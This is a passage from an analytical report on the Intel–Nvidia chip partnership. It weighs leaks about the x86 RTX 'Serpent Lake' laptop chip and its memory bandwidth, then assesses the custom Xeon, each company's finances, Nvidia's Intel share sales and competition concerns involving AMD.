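RedGamingTech therefore supplied nearly all the specifications and warned that they were unofficial. At least seven outlets repeated them over the next six months, and some took them from each other. TrendForce, for example, cited the Chinese site ITHome, which had cited RedGamingTech.

### The name Serpent Lake and the Titan Lake CPU

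RedGamingTech described Serpent Lake as a powerful laptop chip in the style of Strix Halo, with everything outside the GPU based on Titan Lake. PC Gamer wrote in *Intel's 'Serpent Lake' rumoured to be its first chip developed in collaboration* that the code name was arguably the only notable detail, because Intel and Nvidia had already announced the basic idea.

Jaykihn used the same name in a post four months later. Club386's *Intel Serpent Lake chips may feature Nvidia GeForce RTX GPU tiles* reported the post as a new rumor, but the name had been public since December, so Jaykihn's use of it is only weak confirmation.

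The name Serpent Lake doesn't appear on the slide that Moore's Law Is Dead published in May. According to HotHardware's *Intel Titan Lake Rumored for All P-Cores, Hammer Lake to Return Hyper-Threading*, the slide lists Titan Lake "B" with a medium GPU and "BX" with a large one, but doesn't identify the maker of either GPU. Because the slide gave no details of the GPUs, HotHardware inferred that they were Nvidia's. A month later, HotHardware's *Leaked Intel SoC Plan Pairs x86 CPUs With NVIDIA RTX Integrated GPUs* noted that Serpent Lake might be a misnomer, or might refer only to the Titan Lake chips with Nvidia graphics.

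The leaks also conflict over the CPU cores. RedGamingTech expected refined versions of Razor Lake's cores. The Moore's Law Is Dead slide shows the B and BX chips reusing Razor Lake's CPU chiplets. TrendForce's *Intel Roadmap Leak Hints at NVIDIA GPUs in 2028 Titan Lake-B/BX* (2026) lists up to 28 cores of three kinds for the BX. But Sims's *Intel roadmap leak reveals Nova Lake, Razor Lake, Titan Lake*, based largely on DigiTimes, pairs the Nvidia graphics with a new core design called Copper Shark.

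The choice of cores affects the schedule. Titan Lake is due by the end of 2028, according to Wccftech's *Intel PC Platform Roadmap On-Track To Tackle AMD*. If the x86 RTX chip needed Titan Lake's new cores, it could hardly go on sale at the start of that year. Intel could release it earlier with Razor Lake CPU chiplets, although according to RedGamingTech it would still need some other Titan Lake parts.

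### TSMC's N3P process and Rubin graphics

RedGamingTech called N3P, one of TSMC's advanced manufacturing processes, "the likely expectation" for the GPU chiplet and added that the choice could change. Later writers dropped both the uncertainty and the restriction to the GPU chiplet. Gizbot applied N3P to the whole of Serpent Lake, and by May Kundu was reporting that the jointly developed chips "will be manufactured" with it.

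None of these articles offered new evidence for the stronger version. HotHardware wrote in June that nobody outside the companies knew who would make the GPU chiplet, and that it could be Intel. (Rumors that Nvidia will use Intel's factories or packaging for its future Feynman GPUs, such as those in Mujtaba (2026), in *Intel Foundry Securing Packaging &amp; Wafer Deal With NVIDIA*, are a separate matter.)

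The evidence for Rubin graphics is similar. Rubin is the GPU generation in Nvidia's 2026 AI servers, and RedGamingTech thought the x86 RTX chip would "likely" use it or a close variant. Mujtaba (2026), in *Intel's Serpent Lake SoCs With NVIDIA RTX GPU Tiles*, also expected Rubin, but only because the chip was due in 2028. That guess is reasonable but doesn't confirm the leak. TechSpot's *Intel CPUs with Nvidia RTX integrated graphics* cited Kundu's article on the same site as its source for Rubin, although Kundu had not connected Rubin to the PC chip.

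### What "16x LPDDR6" would mean for bandwidth

LPDDR6 is the successor to the low-power memory in today's thin laptops. RedGamingTech wrote only "16x LPDDR6", without saying sixteen of what. Kundu turned this into "up to 16 channels". *Serpent Lake*, an article on Overclocking.com, took it to mean 16 GB of memory and called that a cause for concern given "the current memory situation". The number of channels affects speed but doesn't determine capacity, so a chip with 16 channels could have far more than 16 GB.

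Each piece of LPDDR6 silicon has two sub-channels with 12 data lines each, according to the standard's announcement in EEJournal. Together they make one 24-bit channel. Notebookcheck gives the standard's range as 10.7 to 14.4 billion transfers a second. Some of the bits are overhead. Keysight's *Scale AI* explains that the memory moves 288 bits to deliver 256 bits of data. At the highest speed, one channel therefore delivers:

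24 × 14.4 ÷ 8 × (256 ÷ 288) = 38.4 GB/s

At the lowest speed, it delivers about 28.5 GB/s. The x86 RTX chip's total bandwidth depends on whether the leaked figure of 16 refers to full channels or sub-channels.

| Meaning of "16x" | Total width | Slowest LPDDR6 | Fastest LPDDR6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 full channels | 384 bits | 456 GB/s | 614 GB/s |
| 16 sub-channels | 192 bits | 228 GB/s | 307 GB/s |

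These are maximums, and they assume Intel runs the memory within the standard's range. With full channels, the chip would have more bandwidth than a laptop RTX 5070, which has about 384 GB/s, although its CPU and GPU would share it. With sub-channels, it would be close to Strix Halo and GB10, which were already on sale in 2025. The 6 GB language model in the earlier example could generate at most 76 to 102 tokens a second with full channels and 38 to 51 with sub-channels.

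The slide from Moore's Law Is Dead shows 192-bit LPDDR6 for the B version and 384-bit for the BX. If the slide is genuine and these are the Nvidia chips, Kundu's "up to 16 channels" fits the BX. HotHardware expected such chips to be expensive, partly because the slide seems to put the memory inside the processor package.

### The first quarter of 2028

On 15 June 2026 Özüağ wrote on X that Intel's current roadmap had processors with Nvidia graphics targeted for the first quarter of 2028. He added that they could launch at CES, the January technology show in Las Vegas, if plans did not change. He also contacted the hardware site VideoCardz, according to a copy of its article that Marees posted in *Intel Serpent Lake processors with nVidia graphics planned for Q1 2028*. VideoCardz labeled the story a rumor.

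At least fifteen outlets reported the date, and none named a second source for it. Some overstated the evidence. IBTimes Australia's *Intel and NVIDIA Collaborate on Serpent Lake SoCs With RTX GPU Tiles*, for example, attributed the date to "industry roadmaps and supply chain reports".

In *Intel-Nvidia co-developed PC processor to reportedly debut at CES 2028*, Liang (2026) credited VideoCardz, so the DigiTimes article is not independent confirmation. Of these outlets, DigiTimes is the easiest to mistake for an independent source because it has its own sources in the chip industry. Liang also wrote that the chip "has been added" to Intel's roadmap, which suggests a recent decision, whereas Özüağ had said only that it was on the current roadmap. DigiTimes's May report is more useful as separate evidence, but it put Titan Lake in 2028 without giving a quarter for the Nvidia version.

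Other leaks point to a later release. Overclock3D's *Intel “Serpent Lake” CPUs to integrate Nvidia graphics in 2028/2029* gives Jaykihn's date as late 2028 or early 2029, up to a year after Özüağ's. In September 2025, Moore's Law Is Dead expected the main move to Nvidia graphics in 2029, with Titan Lake as the earliest possibility, according to Notebookcheck's *Intel x Nvidia*. The channel's later slide put the first such chips in 2028, which is consistent with its Titan Lake estimate.

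Özüağ's date fits Anton Shilov's estimate of late 2027 or early 2028, which Tom's Hardware published in September 2025. Shilov based his estimate on normal development times and did not claim to know Intel's schedule, while Özüağ was reporting what he said was that schedule.

Their agreement still adds little evidence. By June 2026, Shilov's estimate had been public for nine months and Zinsner's for three. Anyone who knew both estimates, and that chipmakers like to launch laptop processors at CES, could easily have guessed CES 2028 without seeing a roadmap. A surprising date that later proved right would be much better evidence of inside knowledge. Shilov's reasoning shows that early 2028 is feasible, and Zinsner's remark shows that Intel had roughly that period in mind. Özüağ's report adds only the quarter, and the reliability of that detail depends on his source.

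### The custom Xeon

Leakers have said much less about the custom Xeon. None of the reports about Serpent Lake gives a code name, core count or release date for the Xeon. One likely reason is that Intel has to discuss future PC chips with many laptop and motherboard makers, whose staff can leak the plans, whereas Nvidia is the only announced buyer of the custom Xeon.

Shilov expected Nvidia to use the chip after Vera Rubin, its 2026 server platform. He based this on Huang's statement that a CPU architecture team was involved, which suggested deep changes to the Xeon and therefore a long project. He also thought Nvidia had probably already settled the design of its Feynman GPUs. Kundu instead said the Xeon would work with Blackwell and Rubin, Nvidia's current GPUs. If Zinsner's date of about 2028 is right, Shilov's version is more likely.

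The co-developed x86 CPU did not debut in March 2026, an earlier date suggested by the DigiTimes headline "Intel joins GTC, eyes debut of co-developed x86 CPU with Nvidia" on 16 March. The Xeon that Intel announced for an Nvidia system that month was the standard Xeon 6 in the DGX Rubin NVL8.

### How much weight the leaks deserve

A leaker's record is useful only if the earlier claims were specific enough to check. Club386 calls Jaykihn "often-reliable", but even Jaykihn's claims can be hard to check. Jaykihn described a Nova Lake desktop chip with 12 of Intel's own graphics cores, then wrote in September 2026 that it now belonged to Razor Lake. Tom's Hardware's *Intel reportedly cans 12Xe option for Nova Lake-S desktop* reported that Intel had canceled the Nova Lake version. HotHardware's *Intel's Beefy 12-Core Xe Desktop iGPU May Slip From Nova Lake* pointed out that the new label did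 not necessarily mean a delay or a different design. The original leak may have been accurate when posted, but a false leak would look the same if the leaker later said plans had changed.

Özüağ writes under his own name and used to be an editor at the Turkish site DonanımHaber, so he has a reputation to lose. It is less clear what he saw. TweakTown wrote that he had "apparently seen" the roadmap (*Intel x86 processors with GeForce RTX graphics are reportedly coming in 2028*), and Tech4Gamers wrote that he "claims to have seen" it (*Intel CPUs With NVIDIA RTX Graphics Will Reportedly Launch in Q1 2028*). In his post, which BenchLife quotes in English, he does not say how he learned what was on the roadmap. He also gives late 2027 as an apparent target for Intel's manufacturing work with Apple, so his information can be checked shortly before the x86 RTX chip is due.

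A published document is better evidence than a description because other people can check it for errors. Readers of the Moore's Law Is Dead slide, for example, can see that neither Nvidia nor Serpent Lake appears in the entries for the B and BX chips. But a slide can be fake or out of date, and even a real one shows only what a company planned at the time.

Some claims begin as speculation rather than leaks. HWCooling's *Intel Titan Lake, Hammer Lake CPUs detailed* traced reports of a 100-core Titan Lake to a fan's social media post. The fan had labeled it as speculation, but news sites presented it as fact.

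Intel's plans can also change much closer to release than this. In January 2026 Intel expected Nova Lake at the end of the year. By September HotHardware's *Nova Lake Leak* was describing a slide, apparently from a presentation in China, that put the first sales in early 2027. At the start of December Intel said only that the chips were "arriving soon". If the date of a chip less than a year away can move by a few months, a 2028 target could easily move by more.

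The newest related leak, from November 2026, concerns Razor Lake rather than the x86 RTX chip. eTeknix's *Razor Lake Could Feature Graphics Comparable to an RTX 5070 Ti* describes a processor with up to 32 of Intel's own graphics cores, due around 2028. If that is right, Intel could be selling two large laptop chips at about the same time, one with its own graphics and one with Nvidia's, so reports of a powerful new Intel graphics chip in 2028 may refer to either.

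### Intel's event on 5 January 2027

Intel will hold what it calls its "global flagship event" in Las Vegas on 5 January 2027, during CES. Roach reports in *Intel teases next-gen Nova Lake CPUs as Intel Core Ultra Series 4* that Tan has said Intel will talk more about Nova Lake at the show. Nova Lake is not part of the collaboration with Nvidia, so its launch would not mean that the x86 RTX chip had arrived early.

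Intel may also say something about later products. Robert Hallock, an Intel vice president, told Tom's Hardware in June that he had "all the new CPUs all the way out to 2030", meaning a clear roadmap. An official name or date for the x86 RTX chip would replace much of the leaked material. If Intel doesn't mention the chip, that would mean little, because even Özüağ's date is a full year after the event.

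## Business figures: do both companies have reason to finish the products?

Even an accurate roadmap shows only what a company intends. Chips due around 2028 need at least another year of work and money from both Intel and Nvidia, and either company could lose interest if its business no longer needs them. The two markets for the joint chips were in very different condition when Intel (2026) reported its third-quarter 2026 results.

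| | Servers | PCs |
|---|---|---|
| Joint product | The custom Xeon | The x86 RTX chip |
| Intel's revenue, third quarter of 2026 | $7.3 billion | $8.1 billion |
| Change from a year earlier | Up 78% | Down 5% |
| Intel's main problem | Too few chips to sell | Too few buyers |

Intel was also much less dependent on outside help than when it made the deal. Its operations generated $5.1 billion of cash in the quarter, slightly more than Nvidia's whole investment, and it had just raised $23 billion by selling new shares to the public. In 2025 Intel had reason to please Nvidia as a rescuer, but by late 2026 it needed a commercial reason to finish the joint chips.

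### Intel cannot make enough Xeons

*Intel Hits 15-Year Data Center Growth Record But Falls Short* (Martin, 2026) reports that Intel's server division grew at its fastest rate in 15 years. Intel said that AI agents were increasing customers' interest in both its current and planned products. Those customers were buying ordinary Xeons, so their orders show continued demand for x86 CPUs in AI data centers. That is good for the custom Xeon, but the orders don't show how many customers would pay for one with NVLink.

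Intel could have sold more. Tan was already saying in April, in Intel's *1Q2026 Earnings Call* (2026), that demand exceeded supply, above all for Xeons. In October he gave analysts three causes, which Martin reports:

- Intel was still improving the yield and cycle time of Intel 3, the manufacturing process for the Xeon 6. Yield is the share of chips on a wafer that work, and cycle time is how long a wafer spends in the factory.
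- The whole industry was short of the advanced substrates, or base layers, that Intel needs for its EMIB packaging.
- An explosion that month had killed two workers at an Intel factory in Israel and shut it down. Intel expected to ship fewer of its older, 10-nanometer server CPUs in the fourth quarter as a result.

Only the substrate shortage could directly affect a chip due in 2028, and only if the shortage lasts that long and Intel uses EMIB. The custom Xeon will probably use a newer process than Intel 3, and certainly a newer one than 10-nanometer. But new processes also have yield problems, which are often worse at first.

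The shortage also makes the custom Xeon worth less to Intel. When Intel can sell every Xeon it makes, a CPU for Nvidia takes factory capacity from another customer's CPU, and Intel gains only the difference in profit between the two. Tan said Intel was using the money from its share sale to add capacity. If that removes the shortage by 2028, sales to Nvidia would add to Intel's other sales.

An unnamed executive at a company that builds systems with Intel's chips told Martin that he had not seen the shortage. He suspected that server makers such as Dell had enough CPUs set aside for ordinary companies, while the biggest cloud companies would take everything Intel had. If his guess is right, the unmet demand comes mostly from the kind of customer that also buys Nvidia's racks.

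### How much the custom Xeon could earn

Intel and Nvidia have published no sales forecast for the custom Xeon, but figures for current CPUs give a rough sense of scale. Dean McCarron of Mercury Research, which tracks processor sales, expected Nvidia to deliver close to 4 million of its own CPUs in the fiscal year ending in January 2027, according to Tom's Hardware's *Analyst says Nvidia poised to capture two-thirds of the x86 server CPU* (2026). Data center Xeons sold for about $1,125 on average in 2025. A leaked Morgan Stanley estimate put the price of Nvidia's Vera CPU at around $5,000.

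Suppose that Nvidia bought custom Xeons equal to a tenth of those 4 million CPUs:

400,000 × $1,125 = $450 million a year

400,000 × $5,000 = $2 billion a year

The lower figure is probably too low, because the average Xeon price includes many cheap models. The higher figure uses the price Nvidia charges its customers, which includes Nvidia's profit. Intel's server division was taking in about $29 billion a year at its third-quarter rate, so the custom Xeon would add between 1.5% and 7% to the division's revenue. The assumed tenth is arbitrary, and both results would more than triple if it were a third.

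That is worthwhile, but Intel could do without it. A stronger reason to finish the chip is that Intel has no way into Nvidia's 72-GPU racks without NVLink. The custom Xeon could also help Intel win other custom work, a business whose revenue more than doubled in a year, according to Martin.

### Why Nvidia would sell an x86 rack when it has Vera

Nvidia's finance chief, Colette Kress, said in May 2026 that she expected nearly $20 billion of CPU revenue in the fiscal year. Tom's Hardware compared this with a market of about $30 billion for all x86 server CPUs. Nvidia later said the figure included every Grace and Vera chip inside its AI racks as well as those sold separately. Many of these customers were buying GPUs and got the CPUs as part of the system, so the figure is weak evidence of how Vera would compete with Xeon among customers choosing a CPU on its own.

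In November Kress described demand as still "very strong" and expected CPU revenue to more than double in the next fiscal year, according to *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (Tom's Hardware, 2026). If Nvidia reaches its target for this year, CPU revenue next year would exceed $40 billion.

Nvidia designs Vera itself but would have to pay Intel for each custom Xeon, so it loses money when a customer who would have accepted Vera chooses the Xeon. It gains when a customer who insists on x86 buys a rack that Nvidia could not otherwise have sold.

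The gain is much larger than the loss, because CPUs are a small part of what Nvidia sells. Adding its revenue for the first three quarters of the fiscal year to its forecast for the fourth gives, in billions of dollars:

81.7 + 96.5 + 115.8 + 130 = 424

The $20 billion from CPUs is about 5% of that. If CPUs make up a similar share of a rack's revenue, one additional x86 rack would offset the CPU revenue Nvidia lost on about 20 racks that switched from Vera. The estimate is crude because it uses a company-wide average and counts revenue instead of profit. It also leaves out whatever Nvidia earns by reselling the Xeons, which would make the balance more favorable to Nvidia.

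However, Nvidia can't meet demand either, Kress said in November. While that lasts, selling a rack to a new x86 customer means another customer goes without, so Nvidia gains little from widening its market. The custom Xeon becomes more valuable if supply catches up. *Intel-Aktie* (2026), an article on a German investment site, cites a forecast by the research firm SemiAnalysis that spending on AI chips will be about 28% below earlier estimates in 2028 and 41% below in 2029. If that is right, Nvidia may be looking for customers when the chip arrives.

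### Whether Vera and the custom Xeon have different buyers

Nvidia's executives have said that the two kinds of CPU can coexist. Huang said in September 2025 that the Intel deal would not affect Nvidia's business with Arm, according to Zonebourse's *Jensen Huang affirme que le deal avec Intel n'aura aucun impact*. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia will only produce one 88-core Vera CPU model* (2026) reports that six months later Ian Buck, the Nvidia vice president in charge of selling to large cloud companies, said Nvidia would make only one model of Vera. He said one model could not serve the whole world and was not meant to. Intel and AMD sell dozens of server CPUs for different jobs and budgets.

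Nvidia's ambitions seemed larger by May, when Kress said Vera opened a $200 billion market and would help make Nvidia the world's leading CPU supplier. But Nvidia was still aiming Vera mainly at AI and scientific computing, and GameStar's *Vom GPU-Giganten zum CPU-König* notes that the chip was not a full replacement for x86 in general data centers.

Oracle, a large customer, wants both Nvidia's Arm CPUs and Intel's x86 CPUs, which supports the idea that the chips have different uses. It was among the first companies to receive Nvidia's Vera systems, along with Anthropic, OpenAI and SpaceX, according to GameStar. In October Intel announced plans for a multiyear collaboration with Oracle to offer more Xeon-based computing in Oracle's cloud, including servers with Diamond Rapids.

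Oracle's plans with Intel involve ordinary Xeons in its cloud, not x86 CPUs in Nvidia's racks. All four early Vera customers were willing to use Arm, and they include some of the largest buyers of AI hardware. To sell the custom Xeon, Intel and Nvidia need customers who want 72 closely linked GPUs and also have software they can't or won't move from x86. Banks or government agencies might qualify, since many have a lot of old software, but they usually buy smaller systems. Neither Intel nor Nvidia has said how many such customers it expects.

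The custom Xeon and Vera will therefore compete for some orders, but this is a bigger problem for Intel than for Nvidia. Intel earns money only if the customer picks the Xeon, while Nvidia sells the GPUs and the rest of the rack either way and can promote Vera first.

### A large notebook market, but a shrinking one

At the September 2025 press conference, Huang justified the x86 RTX chip by the size of its market, saying that about 150 million notebooks are sold each year. One percent of that would be 1.5 million chips. The figure includes all notebooks, even Apple's and the cheapest Windows models, so it is an upper limit on the chip's market. Strix Halo and RTX Spark, the nearest equivalents on sale, have so far gone mostly into expensive machines.

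Intel's PC business got worse during 2026. Tan said that PC makers had begun signaling a slowdown and cutting their stocks of processors, according to Martin. Intel forecast that its PC revenue would fall 20% from the third quarter to the fourth, to about $6.5 billion. The slowdown happened because AI data centers were buying so much memory that PC prices had risen sharply. Intel expected the slowdown to last at least through the first half of 2027.

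An x86 RTX chip that arrives in early 2028, the date in the most specific leak, could miss the slump. But if memory is still expensive then, that would hurt its sales more than those of most chips, because a large pool of fast memory is one of its main attractions. A 128 GB laptop for running AI models needs eight times as much memory as a 16 GB one.

Nvidia is contributing to this problem. Tom's Hardware reports that Nvidia's commitments to buy components and manufacturing capacity reached $390 billion in October 2026, up from $279 billion three months earlier. Nvidia attributed most of the increase to multiyear memory agreements. The memory that Nvidia reserves for AI systems is not available to the PC makers who would buy the joint chip.

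A slump can also lead a company to cut development. Intel spent $4.5 billion on research, marketing and administration in the third quarter, 4% more than a year earlier, so it was not cutting spending in every area. That total doesn't show how much went to the x86 RTX chip, or whether Intel had moved engineers from PCs to servers.

PCs are a small but growing business for Nvidia. Its graphics segment, which includes GPUs for PCs, had revenue of $9.8 billion in the quarter that ended in October 2026, up 62% from a year earlier but about 8% of the company's total. The x86 RTX chip would add to that revenue where it replaces Intel's or AMD's built-in graphics, but would add less where the buyer would otherwise have chosen a laptop with a separate Nvidia GPU.

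### Intel's own graphics

Intel has kept developing GPUs since the deal. One is the GPU D-series, a data center product formerly code-named Crescent Island. In October Intel reported that it had published more technical details of the D-series and had shown it running an AI model from Meta. Intel is designing the D-series for inference, one of the main uses of Nvidia's GPUs.

Intel has good reason to keep its Arc graphics for ordinary laptops. Almost every laptop processor needs a GPU, and buying a chiplet from Nvidia for each one would be expensive. An obvious split would be Arc in cheaper processors and Nvidia's graphics in the most powerful ones, where RTX Spark's test scores show Nvidia's lead.

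The division would no longer hold if Intel built a large GPU of its own, as the Razor Lake leak suggests it may. Intel would then have to choose between using its own GPU and sharing the graphics revenue with Nvidia. It faced a similar choice with Kaby Lake-G and dropped AMD's GPU. Nvidia's name might still sell more laptops this time, since many games and AI programs are written with its GPUs in mind.

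### Nvidia's Arm laptops

Nvidia no longer needs Intel to combine Nvidia graphics with a CPU in one laptop package, because RTX Spark already does. Nvidia sells the complete processor, so it probably gets more revenue per laptop than it would from a chiplet in an Intel product, although it has to pay MediaTek.

The two chips may serve different buyers because of the software each runs best. RTX Spark suits people who run AI models or use programs that developers have already adapted to Arm. The x86 RTX chip would suit gamers and companies with old Windows programs, because it would run x86 software without translation.

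In other respects the chips look like direct competitors. Both combine a CPU with RTX graphics for fairly thin laptops, and the same manufacturers would have to decide how many models of each to build. Better translation of x86 software, or more games written for Arm, would also weaken the case for the Intel version before it is released.

By early 2028, RTX Spark will have been on sale for more than a year, and Nvidia should be able to tell from its sales how much it needs x86. If buyers return the laptops because their games don't work, the x86 RTX chip becomes more attractive. If people buy the laptops anyway, Nvidia has less reason to share the market with Intel. If buyers like the laptops but can't afford them, an Intel CPU would not solve that problem.

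### How far Nvidia's shares bind it

Nvidia's $5 billion investment made it one of Intel's larger shareholders. The value of Nvidia's shares in Intel has since changed far more than the outlook for the joint chips.

| Date | Intel shares held | Approximate value |
|---|---|---|
| December 2025 (purchase) | 214.8 million | $5.0 billion paid |
| 31 March 2026 | 214.8 million | $9.5 billion |
| 30 June 2026 | 214.8 million | $30 billion |
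| 30 September 2026 | 161.1 million | $19.4 billion |
| 17 November 2026 | 161.1 million, if Nvidia sold no more | $8.7 billion |

The value on 31 March comes from The Business Times' *Nvidia has US$21 billion SpaceX stake, US$30 billion in Intel shares*, and the values for September and November from *Intel-Aktie*. The value fell between June and September partly because Nvidia sold shares. EconoTimes' *Nvidia’s Filing Shows 7.7 Million More SpaceX Shares* (2026) reports that Nvidia sold 53.7 million shares, a quarter of its holding, during those three months.

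Nvidia did not disclose the prices or exact dates of the sales. It would have recovered its entire $5 billion if the average price was above:

$5,000 million ÷ 53.7 million shares ≈ $93 a share

Intel's shares were worth about $140 each at the end of June and $120 at the end of September, so Nvidia very likely recovered its full investment from the shares it sold. If so, the value of its remaining 161.1 million shares, about 3% of Intel, is all profit.

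The timing of Nvidia's sale of Intel shares suggests that it hadn't lost confidence in the partnership. Nvidia sold after a very large gain, before Intel's shares collapsed in the autumn and before Huang's brief departure in November. *Intel-Aktie* reasonably concludes that the sale alone doesn't show a break between the companies. Nvidia also sold all its Arm shares after investing in Intel, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia turns $5B Intel stock bet into $30B windfall*, yet Arm CPUs are now a business worth billions to it.

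By the same reasoning, the shares Nvidia kept are poor evidence that it will finish the chips. Even though the shares have risen in value, Nvidia has little reason to develop a chip just to support Intel's share price. A $10 rise in that price would add about $1.6 billion to Nvidia's holding, roughly 30 hours of its revenue.

A large order would be a much firmer commitment. Tom's Hardware names eleven suppliers in its account of Nvidia's $390 billion in purchase commitments, and Intel is not among them. The list may be incomplete, and Nvidia may not yet need to order a CPU due in 2028, but it has already committed to $92 billion in purchases for the fiscal year that covers most of 2028.

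Kress, who ran Nvidia while Huang was away, said the company was "rigorously evaluating future investments", according to finanzen.at's *Nvidia's Biggest Stock Holding Isn't a Chipmaker* (2026). The remark concerned Nvidia's financing of other companies, not its joint products. Some commentators had wondered whether a new chief executive would continue the work with Intel. That worry eased when Huang, who had made the deal, returned on 23 November, as reported in The Straits Times' *Nvidia reinstates Jensen Huang as CEO*.

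### What analysts made of the figures

Soon after the deal, *Intel Q3 FY 2025* (2025), from the research firm Futurum Group, argued that the collaboration made Intel relevant to more cloud companies, businesses and consumers. A year later, analysts were judging Intel mainly on its supply problems and the PC slump.

Several analysts cut their ratings or price targets after the October 2026 results, according to *Intel Aktie nach dem Nvidia-Teilverkauf*. Vivek Arya of Bank of America stopped recommending the shares and lowered his target from $145 to $100. Stacy Rasgon of Bernstein cut his from $110 to $75 and called the outlook awful. John Vinh of KeyBanc still recommended the shares, with a target of $140, and New Street Research raised its rating to "buy". The optimists pointed to the growth of Intel's server business and the demand for Xeons.

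These opinions are weak evidence of whether the joint chips will appear, because analysts usually set price targets for the next 12 months. A target of $75 or $140 depends far more on how quickly Intel can make ordinary Xeons than on the joint chips.

### AMD and the competition concerns

AMD has the most to lose of any rival, because both joint chips would compete with its products. The x86 RTX chip would compete with the successors to Strix Halo, and the custom Xeon would give customers who want a rack-scale x86 system an alternative to AMD's racks.

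The partnership had not visibly harmed AMD by late 2026. According to EconoTimes, AMD's data center revenue rose 97% in a year, while Intel's rose 78%. But neither joint chip was on sale, so AMD's growth doesn't show how it would fare against them.

Nvidia could use its strength in AI chips to favor Intel's CPUs, which raises a competition concern. If the only x86 CPU with NVLink came from Intel, a customer who wanted Nvidia's largest racks and x86 software could not choose AMD, even if AMD's CPU was better or cheaper. Nvidia can reply that those customers have no x86 option in these racks today, so the custom Xeon adds a choice. It has also opened NVLink to other CPU makers through its Fusion program, though the first to join use Arm. This argument would be stronger if Nvidia offered AMD the same access on similar terms.

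The partnership could also make Intel and Nvidia less eager to compete with each other. Intel might put less effort into GPUs, for example, if it earned enough from processors with Nvidia's graphics. There is little sign of this so far. Nvidia has expanded Vera and brought an Arm processor to Windows laptops since the deal, and Intel is preparing the D-series. The incentive to hold back would grow if the joint chips became a large part of either company's sales.
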